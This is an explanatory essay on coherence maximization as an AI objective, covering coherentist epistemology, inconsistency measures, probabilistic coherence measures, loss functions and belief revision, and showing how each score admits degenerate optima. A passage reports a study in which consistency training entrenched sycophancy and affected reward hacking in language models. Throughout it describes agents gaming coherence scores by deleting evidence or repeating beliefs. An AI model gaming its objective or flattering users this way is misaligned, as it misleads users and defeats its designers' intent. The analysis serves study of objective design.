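# Coherence maximization as an AI objective and its degenerate solutions

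## What would it mean to give an AI the goal of coherence?

Coherence maximization means choosing beliefs, outputs or actions because they score highest on some measure of how well things fit together. Philosophers have discussed whether coherence can justify beliefs since at least the 1930s. More recently, machine-learning researchers have trained language models to give answers that are consistent with one another. Some writers have also proposed coherence as a goal in itself for artificial agents.

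Suppose a manager asks an assistant to keep an office calendar free of clashes and judges the work by counting double bookings. The count is the objective, a rule that gives every possible calendar a number. An assistant who considers only that number and always picks the calendar with the fewest clashes is a maximizer. The assistant could remove a clash by moving a dentist appointment to Thursday, or remove all clashes by cancelling every appointment. The empty calendar would then keep its perfect score until someone added new appointments. It is a degenerate solution, an option that scores at or near the maximum but lacks what the objective was meant to secure, which in this case is that people meet. The manager could rule it out by forbidding cancellations. That rule would be an external constraint, a requirement outside the score that every solution has to meet.

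### Consistency and coherence

A set of sentences is consistent when all of them could be true together. This is a weak condition, since even unrelated sentences can meet it, such as "Copper conducts electricity", "The shop opens at nine" and "Lisbon lies on a river". Coherence also requires mutual support, which means that the sentences make one another more likely or help to explain one another.

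The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces the main ways philosophers have defined "support". In 1934, A. C. Ewing required every belief in the set to follow logically from the others taken together. The set {A, B, A-and-B} meets this requirement, but hardly any set of everyday beliefs does. In the encyclopedia's example of a robbery, John was at the crime scene, owns a gun of the type the robber used, and deposited a large sum the next day. None of these claims follows logically from the other two, yet they plainly cohere. C. I. Lewis's 1946 definition allows for such cases by requiring instead that each belief become more probable assuming the rest are true. If A is John's presence at the scene, B the gun and C the deposit, the test for A is P(A | B and C) > P(A), and B and C must each pass the same test against the other two.

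The definitions also differ on tautologies, sentences such as "it is raining or it is not" that are true whatever the world is like. A set of tautologies is coherent by Ewing's definition, because each one follows from logic alone, but not by Lewis's, because nothing can raise a probability that is already one. The encyclopedia treats such cases as uninteresting because they make up no significant part of what anyone believes. That is fair for people, but a maximizer that can choose its own beliefs could do very well under Ewing's definition by believing only tautologies.

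Laurence BonJour offered a richer account in 1985. On his view, a system of beliefs must be logically consistent to be coherent at all. Its coherence then rises with its probabilistic consistency and with the number and strength of the inferences that connect its beliefs, and falls when the system splits into unconnected parts or contains unexplained anomalies. BonJour said little about how to weigh these factors when they conflict, but anyone who wants a machine to maximize coherence has to choose weights that combine them into a single number.

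### What has to cohere with what

An instruction to "be coherent" is incomplete unless it specifies what must be consistent with what. For example, a delivery robot might plan a route that assumes a bridge is open while its list of roadworks shows the bridge as closed. This is a conflict among the robot's own beliefs, and it can resolve the conflict by dropping either belief, without checking the bridge.

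Now the robot reaches the bridge and its camera registers a barrier, which conflicts with its belief. The robot can restore coherence by discarding the camera record, though most people would expect it to revise the belief. Otto Neurath, a member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers between the wars, insisted that we can compare statements only with other statements, never with "reality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath* explains that he thought observation enters science as a "protocol statement", a record of who observed what and when. If a protocol clashes with a theory, scientists may cancel the protocol instead of the theory, perhaps because the observer was hallucinating or part of the instrument had failed. This freedom is sensible for a scientific community, but for a maximizer it removes a safeguard. If the robot may delete camera records whenever they lower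 its coherence score, requiring coherence with the evidence is no different from requiring coherence among beliefs.

The remaining candidate is the state of the world, but an actual world contains no contradictions. The bridge either has a barrier across it or doesn't. Any complete, true description of the town would be consistent, whatever state the town was in, so an "inconsistent world-state" must be shorthand for something else.

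Incoherence can mean conflict between agents. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) describes two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying the stop. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside. There is no contradiction in the fact that she wants to climb and he wants to swim, but their desires cannot both be satisfied because each wants them to spend the day together in a different place. Conflicting beliefs work the same way. Two people can disagree about the date of a battle without there being any contradiction in what happened.

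Incoherence can also mean a mismatch between a model and the world. For example, a robot's map might show a footbridge that washed away last winter, which makes the map inconsistent with a true description of the town. An agent able to act can remove the mismatch by either redrawing the map or rebuilding the footbridge.

On both readings, the inconsistency exists only because somebody holds beliefs, aims or a map, so an uninhabited planet has none. A designer who gives an AI the goal of making the world coherent is therefore scoring the world partly by who is in it and what they think.

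### Why the idea attracts

Coherence is appealing in practice because it needs no human labels. Developers usually shape a language model with human judgements: people write sample answers, or mark which of two answers is better. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) argue that good supervision of this kind becomes difficult or impossible to get once models outperform people, and they fine-tune models on labels chosen for their fit with one another. A coherence score is available for any question, including ones that no person can check. But these methods still depend on outside information on the account of Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), who write in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that the supervision comes from what the pretrained model absorbed from its original training data.

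A second appeal is neutrality. Coherence can be scored without favoring any particular values, so a consistent miser can score as well as a consistent philanthropist. This seems like an advantage when people disagree about what an AI should want. Some writers have proposed optimizing AI for "wisdom", which they define as consistency within and between such things as an agent's values, beliefs, plans and actions. But they also include consistency with human values, which is not neutral.

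A neutrally worded objective can still favour some behaviours over others. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately trained a fault into each of 108 open-source models. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training, which pushes a model to give similar outputs across related prompts or repeated samples. The results depended on the fault. Emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that develops from narrow training on something like risky financial advice, fell in 72% of runs. Reward hacking, which means gaming a test instead of doing the task, fell in 63%. Sycophancy, in this case confirming a user's wrong arithmetic, fell in only 25% and usually got worse. Reliance on spurious correlations rose about as often as it fell. Africa and Mani argue that training for consistency removes brittle behaviour and entrenches stable behaviour.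 The sycophantic answers followed one rigid template of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely.

Two of their checks affect how much can be concluded from these figures. Retraining models on a single answer of their own, with no selection for consistency, suppressed reward hacking and emergent misalignment in a similar share of runs but did not amplify sycophancy. So consistency itself may contribute little to the improvements, but selecting for it does seem to cause the increase in sycophancy. That increase also depended on the starting model, since within the Llama 3.1 family, consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 percentage points on average in the base models but left it roughly unchanged in the instruction-tuned versions. Both checks are evidence against neutrality, because the results depended on what was already stable in the model.

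Coherence optimization also resembles how people correct themselves. Qiu and colleagues connect it with reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls described in 1971, in which a person moves back and forth between general principles and judgements about particular cases, revising either until they no longer conflict. For example, someone who thinks that lying is always wrong, but also that one should lie to protect a fugitive from murderers, would need to revise at least one of those beliefs. Reflective equilibrium is a philosophical model of good reasoning, not a finding about psychology, and real people fit it loosely. Grace notes that people do find their preferences in conflict and try to sort them out, but that they stay stubbornly incoherent about the Allais paradox, a well-known set of gambles in which common choices violate the standard theory of rational choice.

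### The coherence theory of justification

An older theory about what justifies a belief lies behind all this. If you ask for someone's reasons, and then for the reasons behind those, the chain seems bound to go on forever, circle back on itself, or stop at a belief that needs no support. Foundationalists say that it stops. BonJour denied that justification runs in a line at all. He thought that coherence justifies a whole system of beliefs, and that a single belief is justified only as part of that system. The usual picture is Neurath's boat, from a 1932 paper, in which sailors must rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never take it apart in dry dock. Zovko and Renić (2024), in *Neurath's Ship Metaphor*, object that any shipbuilder knows plank-by-plank replacement works only in the dock. The objection has some philosophical force, since a dock is a support outside the boat. According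 to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology*, BonJour held that coherence was not sufficient for justification, and he also gave a special role to "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs, the kind that perception produces unbidden. He did so because a system can be perfectly coherent and still be out of touch with the world. Most modern coherentists offer coherence as a theory of justification and do not claim that it makes a belief true.

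### The coherence theorems of decision theory

In discussions of AI risk, "coherence" often refers instead to a family of arguments about preferences. Their standard of rationality is maximizing expected utility, which means giving each outcome a number, weighting the numbers by probability, and choosing the action with the highest total. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) summarizes the claim that an agent that departs from this standard must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and in at least one situation certainly does better. The label itself is disputed, and the Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page lists a post titled *There are no coherence theorems*.

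In Grace's example, an assistant program agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, $1 more than the original price, for a membership that excludes daytime use and includes classes the user can't attend. If the program prefers more money to less and better memberships to worse, it has wasted money by weighing those preferences differently from one offer to the next.

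Coherence arguments don't determine what an agent should want. Shah shows that any behaviour perfectly maximizes some utility function, such as one that gives 1 when the agent does what it was going to do anyway, given the whole history so far, and 0 otherwise. This holds even for a robot that only twitches. Grace replies that the agent's real internal preferences matter, not the ones an observer could invent for it. Where those real preferences conflict, the agent, its makers or its competitors have an incentive that pushes it toward coherence. Her reply seems right as far as it goes, but the goal must still come from somewhere else. In her example, a creature that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, but it will still want balls rather than something unrelated.

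A coherence maximizer has no particular reason to settle on twelve. Ceasing to care about balls would end the conflict just as well, and the maximizer would do that if it gave a higher score. The agents decision theorists describe make their preferences consistent in order to get more of what they want. For a coherence maximizer, consistency is the goal itself, and it will sacrifice everything else for it unless something outside the score prevents it. Is the highest-scoring state worth aiming for, then, and if not, what has to be added to the objective?

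## How is coherence measured, and what scores best?

A machine needs a formula for coherence before it can maximize it. Logicians mostly count contradictions. Cognitive scientists score how well a division of claims into accepted and rejected fits the links between them. Philosophers compare probabilities, and some machine-learning research treats inconsistency as a loss, the number that training reduces. These formulas differ widely, but each can be tested by finding the option that scores best when nothing outside the formula limits the choice.

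### Counting contradictions

Suppose a visitor to a town has written down five things about its museum:

1. The museum is open today.
2. The museum is not open today.
3. If the museum is open, its café is open.
4. The café is not open.
5. The number 14 bus stops outside.

In logical shorthand, the list is {p, not-p, if p then q, not-q, r}. It is a belief base, a finite list of sentences that an agent holds, and it contains two conflicts. Sentences 1 and 2 contradict each other, and sentences 1, 3 and 4 cannot all be true. Logicians call each of these groups a minimal inconsistent subset because removing any one sentence from the group makes it consistent. Doder and Vesic, in *How to Decrease and Resolve Inconsistency of a Knowledge Base?*, use a base of exactly this form to illustrate a measure that counts such subsets, which gives the visitor's notes a score of 2.

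Other measures give different scores. The contension measure is the smallest number of basic claims that must be treated as both true and false so that no sentence in the base is simply false. Treating "the museum is open" this way is enough, so the notes score 1. Kuhlmann, Gessler and colleagues (2023) give algorithms for this measure and five others in *Comparison of SAT-Based and ASP-Based Algorithms for Inconsistency Measurement*. In *Measuring the Good and the Bad in Inconsistent Information*, Grant and Hunter prove that the measures they examine are pairwise incompatible and conclude that inconsistency has several dimensions.

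The measures do agree about the bottom of the scale. Kuhlmann and colleagues require only that a measure never goes below zero and gives zero to consistent bases and to no others. Doder and Vesic use a stricter definition with three axioms. Writing Inc(K) for the inconsistency of a base K, they are:

- **Consistency:** Inc(K) = 0 exactly when K is consistent.
- **Monotony:** Inc(K ∪ L) ≥ Inc(K), so adding sentences never lowers the score.
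- **Free-formula independence:** adding a sentence that belongs to no minimal inconsistent subset of the enlarged base leaves the score as it was.

Suppose an agent deletes some sentences from K, leaving K′. Since K is K′ with sentences added, monotony gives Inc(K) ≥ Inc(K′), so deletion never raises inconsistency. Deleting every sentence leaves the empty base, which is consistent because it contains no sentence that could be false. The empty base scores zero, the lowest possible score, so it is a global optimum whatever the agent initially believed. This result needs only the consistency axiom, so it also holds for measures that lack the other two.

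The visitor could resolve both conflicts by deleting sentence 1. The remaining four sentences are consistent: the museum and the café are closed, and the bus stops outside. Deleting all five sentences also brings the score to zero, so the measure rates the two repairs equally. Of the 32 ways to keep some, all or none of the five sentences, 22 score zero. Sixteen of these leave out sentence 1. The other six keep it but drop sentence 2 and at least one of the two sentences about the café.

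The sentence about the bus plays no part in either conflict, so by free-formula independence, keeping or removing it doesn't change the score. An agent penalized even slightly for using memory would drop it.

Monotony also makes the empty base the safest one to hold. Whatever new sentences N an agent later has to accept, Inc(K ∪ N) ≥ Inc(N), so an agent that starts with no beliefs never ends up with a worse score than one that starts with K. In decision-theoretic terms, holding any belief that could be false is a dominated strategy, because accepting its negation would leave the agent with no prior beliefs at zero and the agent with that belief above zero.

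A designer might try to prevent this by dividing the number of conflicts by the number of sentences. The museum notes would then score 2/5. Adding 95 harmless facts about bus routes would lower that to 2/100 without resolving either conflict, and a single uncontroversial sentence would still get a perfect score of zero. An agent that cannot resolve a conflict could therefore improve its score by padding its beliefs, and it would still have no reason to keep the ones that matter.

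The agent can also reach zero by weakening sentences, which means replacing them with something that follows from them. "The café is open" might become "The café or the shop is open". Doder and Vesic study weakening instead of deletion, which they call "the most drastic operation". Some measures satisfy a further condition called dominance, under which weakening a sentence that is not itself contradictory never raises the score, though the count of minimal inconsistent subsets does not satisfy it. If the agent weakens every sentence to a tautology, the base will score zero on any measure, with as many sentences as before but no content. Doder and Vesic avoid this by making the smallest changes that restore consistency and by aiming to save as much information as possible, which is a second objective alongside consistency.

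### Accepting and rejecting claims

Inconsistency measures ignore mutual support, so an agent that believes nothing gets a perfect score. *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) includes support in its score. It starts with a fixed set of elements, which may be claims, concepts, goals or actions. Two elements have a positive constraint between them if they fit together, for example because one explains the other, and a negative constraint if they resist fitting together, because they contradict each other or compete. Each constraint has a weight.

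The agent puts every element into one of two sets, A for accepted and R for rejected. It satisfies a positive constraint by putting both elements on the same side, and a negative constraint by putting them on opposite sides. The coherence W of the resulting partition is the total weight of the constraints it satisfies:

W = (weight of positive constraints with both elements on the same side) + (weight of negative constraints with the elements on opposite sides)

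Thagard and Verbeurgt illustrate this with four elements, including two competing hypotheses, one of which explains more than the other. Suppose the hypotheses are that it rained in the night and that a street-cleaning lorry passed, and the other two elements are that the garden is wet and that the street is wet. Rain would explain both, while the lorry would explain only the wet street. These three explanatory links are positive constraints, and the competition between the hypotheses is a negative constraint. Thagard and Verbeurgt report that their better algorithms reach the sensible conclusion, which is to accept rain, the wet garden and the wet street and to reject the lorry.

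If every constraint has weight 1, that partition scores 3 out of 4. No partition can score 4, because each one violates at least one of the three constraints linking rain, the lorry and the wet street. But five other partitions also score 3, as the first column of numbers shows.

| Accepted elements | All weights 1 | Rivalry has weight 2 | Rivalry has weight 2, plus 1 for each accepted observation |
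|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, wet garden, wet street | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Rain, wet garden | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Lorry, wet street | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Lorry | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Everything | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Rejecting everything does so well because it puts every pair of elements on the same side, which satisfies every positive constraint and fails every negative one. Where there are no negative constraints, rejecting everything and accepting everything both earn a perfect score. Heavier negative constraints make rejecting everything less competitive. If the weight of the negative constraint between rain and lorry is doubled, it scores 3 points, one less than the best score.

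Another tie occurs whatever the weights are. Both rules depend only on whether two elements are on the same side, so swapping A and R does not change W, and every best partition has an equally good mirror image. The mirror image of the sensible conclusion is the row in which the agent accepts only the lorry. That agent believes that a lorry cleaned the street, that it did not rain, and that the street and garden are both dry. In the textbook chapter *Coherence*, Blokpoel and van Rooij (2025) point out that someone who flipped every belief would be just as coherent as before. That person would deny that Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands and believe that the Moon is made of cheese.

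Thagard and Verbeurgt break the tie by giving priority to data, meaning elements that describe the results of observation or experiment. Blokpoel and van Rooij define two versions of this. In foundational coherence, the agent must accept every data element and maximizes W over the partitions that remain. This excludes the mirror image, which rejects the data. In discriminating coherence, the agent earns a bonus for each data element it accepts, but can reject one if doing so gains more than the bonus elsewhere. The last column of the table applies this version to the two wet surfaces, with a bonus of 1 each. The sensible partition is now the only one with the highest score, 6.

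Giving priority to data has limits that follow from the formulas. If no chain of constraints connects a group of beliefs to any observation, the agent can swap which of them it accepts and rejects without changing its score, even under the foundational version. Under the discriminating version, swapping every acceptance and rejection leaves the score unchanged whenever the accepted and rejected observations carry equal total weight. The bonus must also be large enough to keep an observation accepted. Suppose an observation carries a bonus of 1 and has a positive constraint of weight 3 with a hypothesis that the agent rejects. Rejecting the observation as well loses 1 point and gains 3.

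The Vienna Circle problem from earlier arises again when choosing weights. Somebody has to tell the agent which elements are observations and how much each one counts, since neither can be determined from the coherence score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore classes Thagard's theory as weak foundationalism rather than a pure coherence theory. Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge that all the coherence theories implemented on computers by the time they wrote favoured some elements in this way.

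Another external constraint in the model is the fixed list of elements. An agent maximizing W has no reason to delete an element, because that also removes any points earned from its constraints. But if it could invent elements, it could raise W without limit by adding claims that all support one another. To compare problems of different sizes, Thagard and Verbeurgt suggest dividing W by the total weight of all constraints. With equal weights, the sensible partition scores 3/4 on this ratio. If the agent avoids considering the rival explanation by deleting the lorry from the list, only two positive constraints remain, it satisfies both, and its score rises to 1.

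The score can also miss contradictions, because the constraints link only pairs of claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three claims about the heights of Jane, Martha and Karen. The first is that Jane is taller than Martha, the second that Karen is shorter than Martha, and the third that Jane is shorter than Karen. Any two of these claims are compatible, so no pair calls for a negative constraint, and an agent could accept all three without penalty. Thagard reports methods for converting such cases into pairwise constraints, but a designer has to apply them.

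Finding the best partition is hard, although rejecting every element takes no search. With 100 elements there are 2^100 partitions, about 1.27 × 10^30, and Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm solves every instance unless P = NP. One of their methods guarantees at least 87.8% of the best possible weight, but Blokpoel and van Rooij note that a partition close to the maximum score can be arbitrarily different from the best one. A high score therefore doesn't assure us that a system with thousands of beliefs has accepted the same claims as it would under the best partition.

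### Comparing probabilities

Philosophers who wanted a finer scale turned C. I. Lewis's idea of mutual support into numerical measures. The measures below apply to a set of beliefs A₁ to Aₙ and a probability function P that assigns a probability to each combination of them.

Tomoji Shogenji's ratio, from 1999, compares the chance that all the beliefs are true with what that chance would be if they had nothing to do with one another:

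P(A₁ and … and Aₙ) / (P(A₁) × … × P(Aₙ))

Independent beliefs score 1, beliefs that support one another score more, and there is no maximum. David Glass and Erik Olsson each proposed a measure of relative overlap in 2002, which takes the chance that all the beliefs are true as a share of the chance that at least one is:

P(A₁ and … and Aₙ) / P(A₁ or … or Aₙ)

This runs from 0 to 1. Branden Fitelson's measure, from 2003, is an average of how strongly the members of the set support one another. For ordinary claims that could be true or false, the degree to which B supports A is

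(P(B | A) − P(B | not-A)) / (P(B | A) + P(B | not-A))

which reaches 1 when B could not be true without A. With two beliefs, the measure averages the support that each gives the other. With more, it also includes the support that combinations of beliefs give to each member.

*Coherence and probability* (Roche, 2013) illustrates such measures with a card drawn at random from a standard deck. One belief is that the card is a heart, and the other is that it is red. The chance of a heart is 1/4, the chance of red is 1/2, and every heart is red, so the chance of both is 1/4. Shogenji's ratio is (1/4) / (1/8) = 2, and the overlap is (1/4) / (1/2) = 0.5. On Fitelson's measure, "red" supports "heart" to degree 0.5 and "heart" supports "red" to degree 1, which averages 0.75.

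If the agent replaces "red" with a rewording of its first belief, such as "the card's suit is hearts", the two wordings are true in exactly the same cases.

| Beliefs | Shogenji's ratio | Overlap | Fitelson's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heart" and "red" | 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| "Heart", stated twice | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| "Seven of hearts", stated twice | 52 | 1 | 1 |

Stating the same belief twice gives the maximum overlap and the maximum value of Fitelson's measure, and further copies change neither. Shogenji's ratio keeps rising, because n copies of a belief A score (1 / P(A))^(n − 1). Five wordings of the belief that a drawn card is a heart score 256, and five wordings of the belief that it is the seven of hearts score more than seven million. An agent that maximized this ratio would choose the least likely claim it could find and repeat it as many times as it could.

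This behaviour has a reasonable basis, because agreement is more striking when two independent witnesses both name John as the thief than when both say it was John, Paul or Mary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Olsson suggested that overlap measures how far a set of reports agrees, while Shogenji's ratio measures how striking the agreement is. Both uses assume that someone else produced the reports, but an agent that writes its own can produce as much striking agreement as it wants.

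Deletion works differently here than with inconsistency measures. Roche assumes that only sets of two or more claims have a degree of coherence, so an agent cannot score well by believing nothing, but it can still gain by believing less. Koscholke, Schippers and Stegmann (2018), in *New Hope for Relative Overlap Measures of Coherence*, stress that adding a belief can never raise the overlap. It cannot raise the chance that all the beliefs are true or lower the chance that at least one is. So dropping a belief never lowers the score as long as two remain.

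They test this on a standard example about a pet called Tweety. One source says that Tweety is a bird, and another says that Tweety lives on the ground, which is odd for a bird. A third then says that Tweety is a penguin, which explains how the first two claims can both be true. Philosophers give the case a 1% chance that all three claims are true, a 1% chance that none is, and a 49% chance each for "bird" alone and "ground-dweller" alone. The overlap is about 0.01 both before and after the penguin claim is added, while Shogenji's ratio rises from 0.04 to 4, which matches most people's judgement much better.

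Koscholke and colleagues repair the overlap measure by averaging it over every way of comparing one part of the set with another. With their version, the score rises from about 0.01 to 0.18 when the penguin is added, so an agent no longer has a general reason to drop beliefs. The repair doesn't fix the problem of repetition. If all the beliefs are equivalent, every part of the set overlaps perfectly with every other, so the average is still 1.

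The easiest way for an agent to raise its coherence score is to restate the beliefs it already has. Moretti and Akiba's *Probabilistic Measures of Coherence and the Problem of Belief Individuation* shows that the measures give different scores to the same information depending on how an agent divides it into sentences. Suppose the agent believes that the card is a heart and that a separate coin landed heads. The beliefs are independent, so Shogenji's ratio is 1, and the overlap is 0.2. If the agent restates them as "heart and heads" and "heart", the information is the same, but the ratio rises to 4 and the overlap to 0.5.

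The same method works for any set of beliefs that has some chance of being true together. The agent joins them all into one long sentence, writes that sentence twice with the parts in a different order, and scores a perfect 1 on overlap. Unlike deleting beliefs, this preserves their content, but the score no longer measures how separate beliefs bear on one another. Moretti and Akiba conclude that a notion of coherence that an agent can gain so easily can hardly count as a virtue.

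The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that these worries seem to assume that coherence applies to bare sets of propositions, when it is better understood as a property of what several sources have reported. This is a fair defence of the measures when the sources are witnesses, since a court would not count one witness as two because she repeated herself. It helps much less with an agent's own beliefs, because the agent decides where one belief stops and the next begins. A designer could fix the list of sentences in advance, but that is again an external constraint.

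### Inconsistency as a loss function

None of these measures lets an agent partly trust a source, which people usually do when sources disagree. Richardson (2022), in *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph*, uses a framework that does. A probabilistic dependency graph is a diagram whose points are variables, such as tomorrow's weather or the label on an email. An arrow from X to Y gives probabilities for Y given each value of X, and an arrow with no starting variable gives probabilities for the variable it points to. Each arrow L also has a number βₗ for the modeller's confidence in it. Several arrows can point to the same variable and contradict one another.

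To measure the contradiction, take any single probability distribution μ over all the variables together and work out how badly it fits each arrow. The yardstick is relative entropy, written D, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, which is zero when they are the same. The total misfit is

Inc(μ) = sum over arrows of βₗ × the average of D(μ(Y | x) ‖ pₗ(Y | x))

where pₗ is what the arrow says and the average runs over the values x of the variable it starts from. The inconsistency of the graph is the lowest total misfit that any μ can achieve. In other words, it is the cost of the best compromise.

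Say a weather app gives a 90% chance of rain tomorrow and a neighbour gives 10%. For two sources p and q on one variable, with confidences r and s, Richardson derives a direct formula:

inconsistency = −(r + s) × log of the sum over x of (p(x)^r × q(x)^s)^(1/(r + s))

With a confidence of 1 in each source, the sum is 0.6 and the inconsistency is −2 × log 0.6, or about 1.02 using natural logarithms. The best compromise is a 50% chance of rain. If the agent halves its confidence in the neighbour without learning anything about the weather, the inconsistency falls to about 0.67. At a confidence of 0.1 it is about 0.17, and at a confidence of 0 it is 0, because an arrow with no confidence has no effect.

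Richardson proves that removing an arrow or lowering a confidence never raises inconsistency. An agent free to set its own confidences can therefore always reach zero inconsistency by setting them all to zero. It can still do so if its total confidence is fixed. For example, if it has one unit of confidence to divide between the app and the neighbour, it can reach zero inconsistency by giving the whole unit to one of them.

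However, lowering confidence does not always lower inconsistency. The simplest exception is a source that already agrees with everything else, which leaves nothing to reduce. Richardson gives a stranger exception, which combines a spam filter that sorts emails by a fixed rule, correct labels that also follow a fixed rule, and a distribution describing which emails arrive. If the filter is right about 80% of the emails, the inconsistency is −β × log 0.8, or about 0.22β, where β is the confidence in the distribution. This result does not depend on confidence in the filter, so cutting that confidence from 10 to 0.01 changes nothing. Only cutting it to exactly zero would make a difference, by removing the filter and its conflict from the graph.

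This happens because both rules are absolute. If the filter marks an email as spam and the correct label is "not spam", no compromise is possible, since any departure from either rule makes the inconsistency infinite. The only distributions left are those in which the filter is always right, so the agent has to leave out the 20% of emails that the filter gets wrong. Leaving them out adds more inconsistency the more firmly the agent believes that those emails arrive, so the easy way to reduce inconsistency is to doubt that they do.

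The same formula also yields a loss used in ordinary, useful training. If an agent holds a distribution p with confidence 1 and is certain that outcome x occurred, the inconsistency is −log p(x), the surprisal of x. An agent that had given the outcome a 25% chance scores about 1.39, and one that had given it 90% scores about 0.11. The average surprisal over many examples is cross-entropy, the loss developers most often use to train models that predict labels. Richardson shows that cross-entropy equals the inconsistency between a predictor and data in which the modeller has infinite confidence, apart from a constant that depends only on the data.

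Much of machine learning already maximizes coherence in this sense and produces good predictors. This works because the model's confidence in the data cannot be lowered, so the model can reduce the loss only by predicting better. If training could also adjust that confidence, it would reduce it to zero and the model would learn nothing.

### What each measure rewards

The table assumes in each case that the agent can choose freely whatever the formula leaves open.

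| Measure | An option with the best possible score | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Any inconsistency measure, including the count of minimal conflicts and contension | The empty belief base | Every belief, including those involved in no conflict |
| Constraint satisfaction without priority for data | The mirror image of any best partition, or rejecting everything if there are no negative constraints | Any connection between accepting a claim and its being true |
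| Share of constraints satisfied, with a free choice of elements | A list with no rival hypotheses on it | The alternatives it should have compared |
| Shogenji's ratio | None, since the score rises without limit as the agent repeats one improbable belief | Variety, and any reason to prefer likely claims |
| Relative overlap and Fitelson's measure | One belief stated twice, or all beliefs joined into one sentence and stated twice | Support between separate beliefs |
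| Inconsistency of a probabilistic dependency graph | No confidence in any source, or all of it in one | What the other sources could have taught it |

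## Do the rules of belief revision forbid throwing beliefs away?

An agent scored only on consistency can get the highest score by believing nothing, so a designer might add rules about how it may change its beliefs. The standard rules come from the AGM model, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. These rules allow an agent to lose almost everything it believes, although many logicians describe the model's central idea as minimal change, meaning that an agent should give up no more than it has to. If the rules did require minimal change, a designer could impose them as an external constraint to stop the agent from emptying its belief base.

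### How an agent gives up a belief

The AGM model represents an agent by its belief set K, which contains everything that follows logically from it. Logicians write Cn(A) for all the consequences of a set A, so K = Cn(K). Nobody believes every consequence of their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) reports that Isaac Levi therefore took K to contain what the agent is committed to believing. The smallest belief set is Cn(∅), which contains only tautologies, so an agent that holds it has no view about anything in the world.

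The agent can change K in three ways. Expansion, K + p, adds p and whatever then follows, and removes nothing. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and whatever else has to go so that p no longer follows. Revision, K \* p, adds p and removes whatever would conflict with it.

Suppose an agent believes that the bakery is open (b) and that the ferry is running (f), and that its language covers no other subject. To contract by b, it must do more than delete that one sentence, because K also contains "the ferry is running" and "if the ferry is running, the bakery is open", which together imply b. The agent therefore looks for remainders, the largest subsets of K that do not imply b. There are two of them:

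- Cn({f}), everything that follows from "the ferry is running"
- Cn({b ↔ f}), everything that follows from "the bakery is open exactly when the ferry is running"

The second remainder looks odd, but an agent that believes both b and f is committed to b ↔ f, which doesn't imply b by itself.

A selection function, written γ, picks the remainders the agent considers best, and the agent keeps only the sentences that all the selected remainders share. This is partial meet contraction. In symbols, where K⊥p is the set of remainders:

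K ÷ p = ⋂ γ(K⊥p)

Partial meet contraction has two limiting cases. In maxichoice contraction the agent always selects exactly one remainder, and in full meet contraction it selects all of them. To revise by p, the agent first contracts by the negation of p and then adds p. This rule is called the Levi identity: K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

| Remainders selected | What the agent believes after giving up b | What it believes after learning that the bakery is closed |
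|---|---|---|
| Cn({f}) | The ferry is running | The bakery is closed and the ferry is running |
| Cn({b ↔ f}) | The bakery is open exactly when the ferry is running | The bakery is closed and the ferry is not running |
| Both (full meet) | If the bakery is open, the ferry is running | The bakery is closed |

Most people would prefer the first row, but logic alone gives no reason to choose it over the second, in which news about a bakery convinces the agent that the ferry has stopped. In the third row, the agent declines to choose between the first two outcomes and ends up with no view about the ferry.

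The same operations are easier to picture using possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. A belief set corresponds to the set of worlds the agent has not ruled out. Contracting by p adds to this set some worlds where p is false. Full meet contraction adds all of them, and maxichoice contraction adds just one.

Maxichoice contraction loses the least, but revision based on it leaves the agent with a belief about everything its language can express. Suppose the language also covers whether it is raining in Lisbon, and the agent has no view about that. When it learns that the bakery is closed, a maxichoice agent adds a single world where the bakery is closed to those it considers possible, then rules out all the worlds it started with, because the bakery is open in them. In the one remaining world, it either is or isn't raining in Lisbon, so the agent now has a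 belief about the weather there, although it learned only that the bakery is closed.

### The postulates

The AGM postulates state what any acceptable operation must do, whatever the agent's preferences. There are six basic ones for contraction.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ p = Cn(K ÷ p) | The result contains all its own consequences |
| Success | If p ∉ Cn(∅), then p ∉ K ÷ p | The agent stops believing p, unless p is a tautology |
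| Inclusion | K ÷ p ⊆ K | The agent gains no new beliefs |
| Vacuity | If p ∉ K, then K ÷ p = K | If the agent did not believe p, nothing changes |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K ÷ p = K ÷ q | The wording of p makes no difference |
| Recovery | K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p | Adding p back restores every original belief |

The six basic postulates for revision are similar, with Consistency in place of Recovery.

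| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K \* p = Cn(K \* p) | The result contains all its own consequences |
| Success | p ∈ K \* p | The agent accepts p |
| Inclusion | K \* p ⊆ K + p | The agent gains nothing that does not follow from p and its old beliefs |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K \* p = K + p | If p does not conflict with the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all and adds p |
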